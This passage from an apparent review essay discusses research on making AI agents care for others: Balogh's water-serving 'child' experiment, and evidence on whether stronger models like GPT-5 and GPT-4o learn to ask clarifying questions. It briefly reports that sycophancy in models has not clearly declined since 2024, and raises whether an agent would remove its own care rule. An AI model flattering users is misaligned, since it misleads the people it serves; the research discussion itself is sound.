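| Continue the game | 0.2 | Too little time is left to replace the water and serve it |
| Replace the water | 1 | The child can still serve clean water in time |

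The child must replace the water, however many points the game offers. If it instead gave the other's utility an ordinary weight *w* of 0.5, and relieving someone's thirst was worth 10, it would go back to its game as soon as the game was worth more than 5. In Balogh's tests, networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, including after further learning. He also proves that a learner whose goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to others will learn the same behavior no matter what harms those others, so getting better at its own task will never teach it concern for them.

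The experiment leaves out most of what makes helping hard. Designers described every situation to the child in terms of 27 roles, so it never had to work out from someone's words that they were thirsty. The rule also prevents only listed harms, so bringing the water early is no better than bringing it at the last moment, and nothing makes the child check whether the person would prefer tea. Hinton expects a caring AI not to want to switch off its care, but Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the rule if it could remove it. He also did not measure whether the child became more capable than its mother. Nobody has yet shown that either proposal works in a language model that talks to people.

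### Whether stronger models learn this anyway

Special training would be unnecessary if general ability brought these capacities with it. The best evidence for this in the studies above is that programmers were as satisfied with GPT-5 as with a model trained specifically to collaborate, and GPT-5 solved more of their problems. In the software tests, GPT-5 also scored higher than its smaller versions for sparing the user effort (36.6, against 15.9 and 11.1). But this measure counts a wrong answer as high effort if the model asked no question, so a model can improve its score just by being right more often. The story of Mary and the moldy crisps is better evidence than these scores, because GPT-4o had the capacity and needed only a reminder to use it.

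Other results suggest that having an ability doesn't make a model use it habitually. GPT-4o asked for clarification in only 15% of CollabLLM's ambiguous cases, no more often than the much smaller Llama model. In AM-Bench (2026), the models that did best with complete instructions did worst with incomplete ones. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on the task alone, it got much better at the task but worse at following preferences. Sycophancy hasn't clearly declined since 2024, although models have improved greatly at almost everything else.

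The most plausible explanation is that stronger models know more about what people need, but their training determines whether they act on that knowledge. This is hard to test on commercial models because their developers don't publish most of their training methods. If next year's assistants ask better questions, outsiders won't know whether the assistants inferred that they should or were rewarded for it in training.
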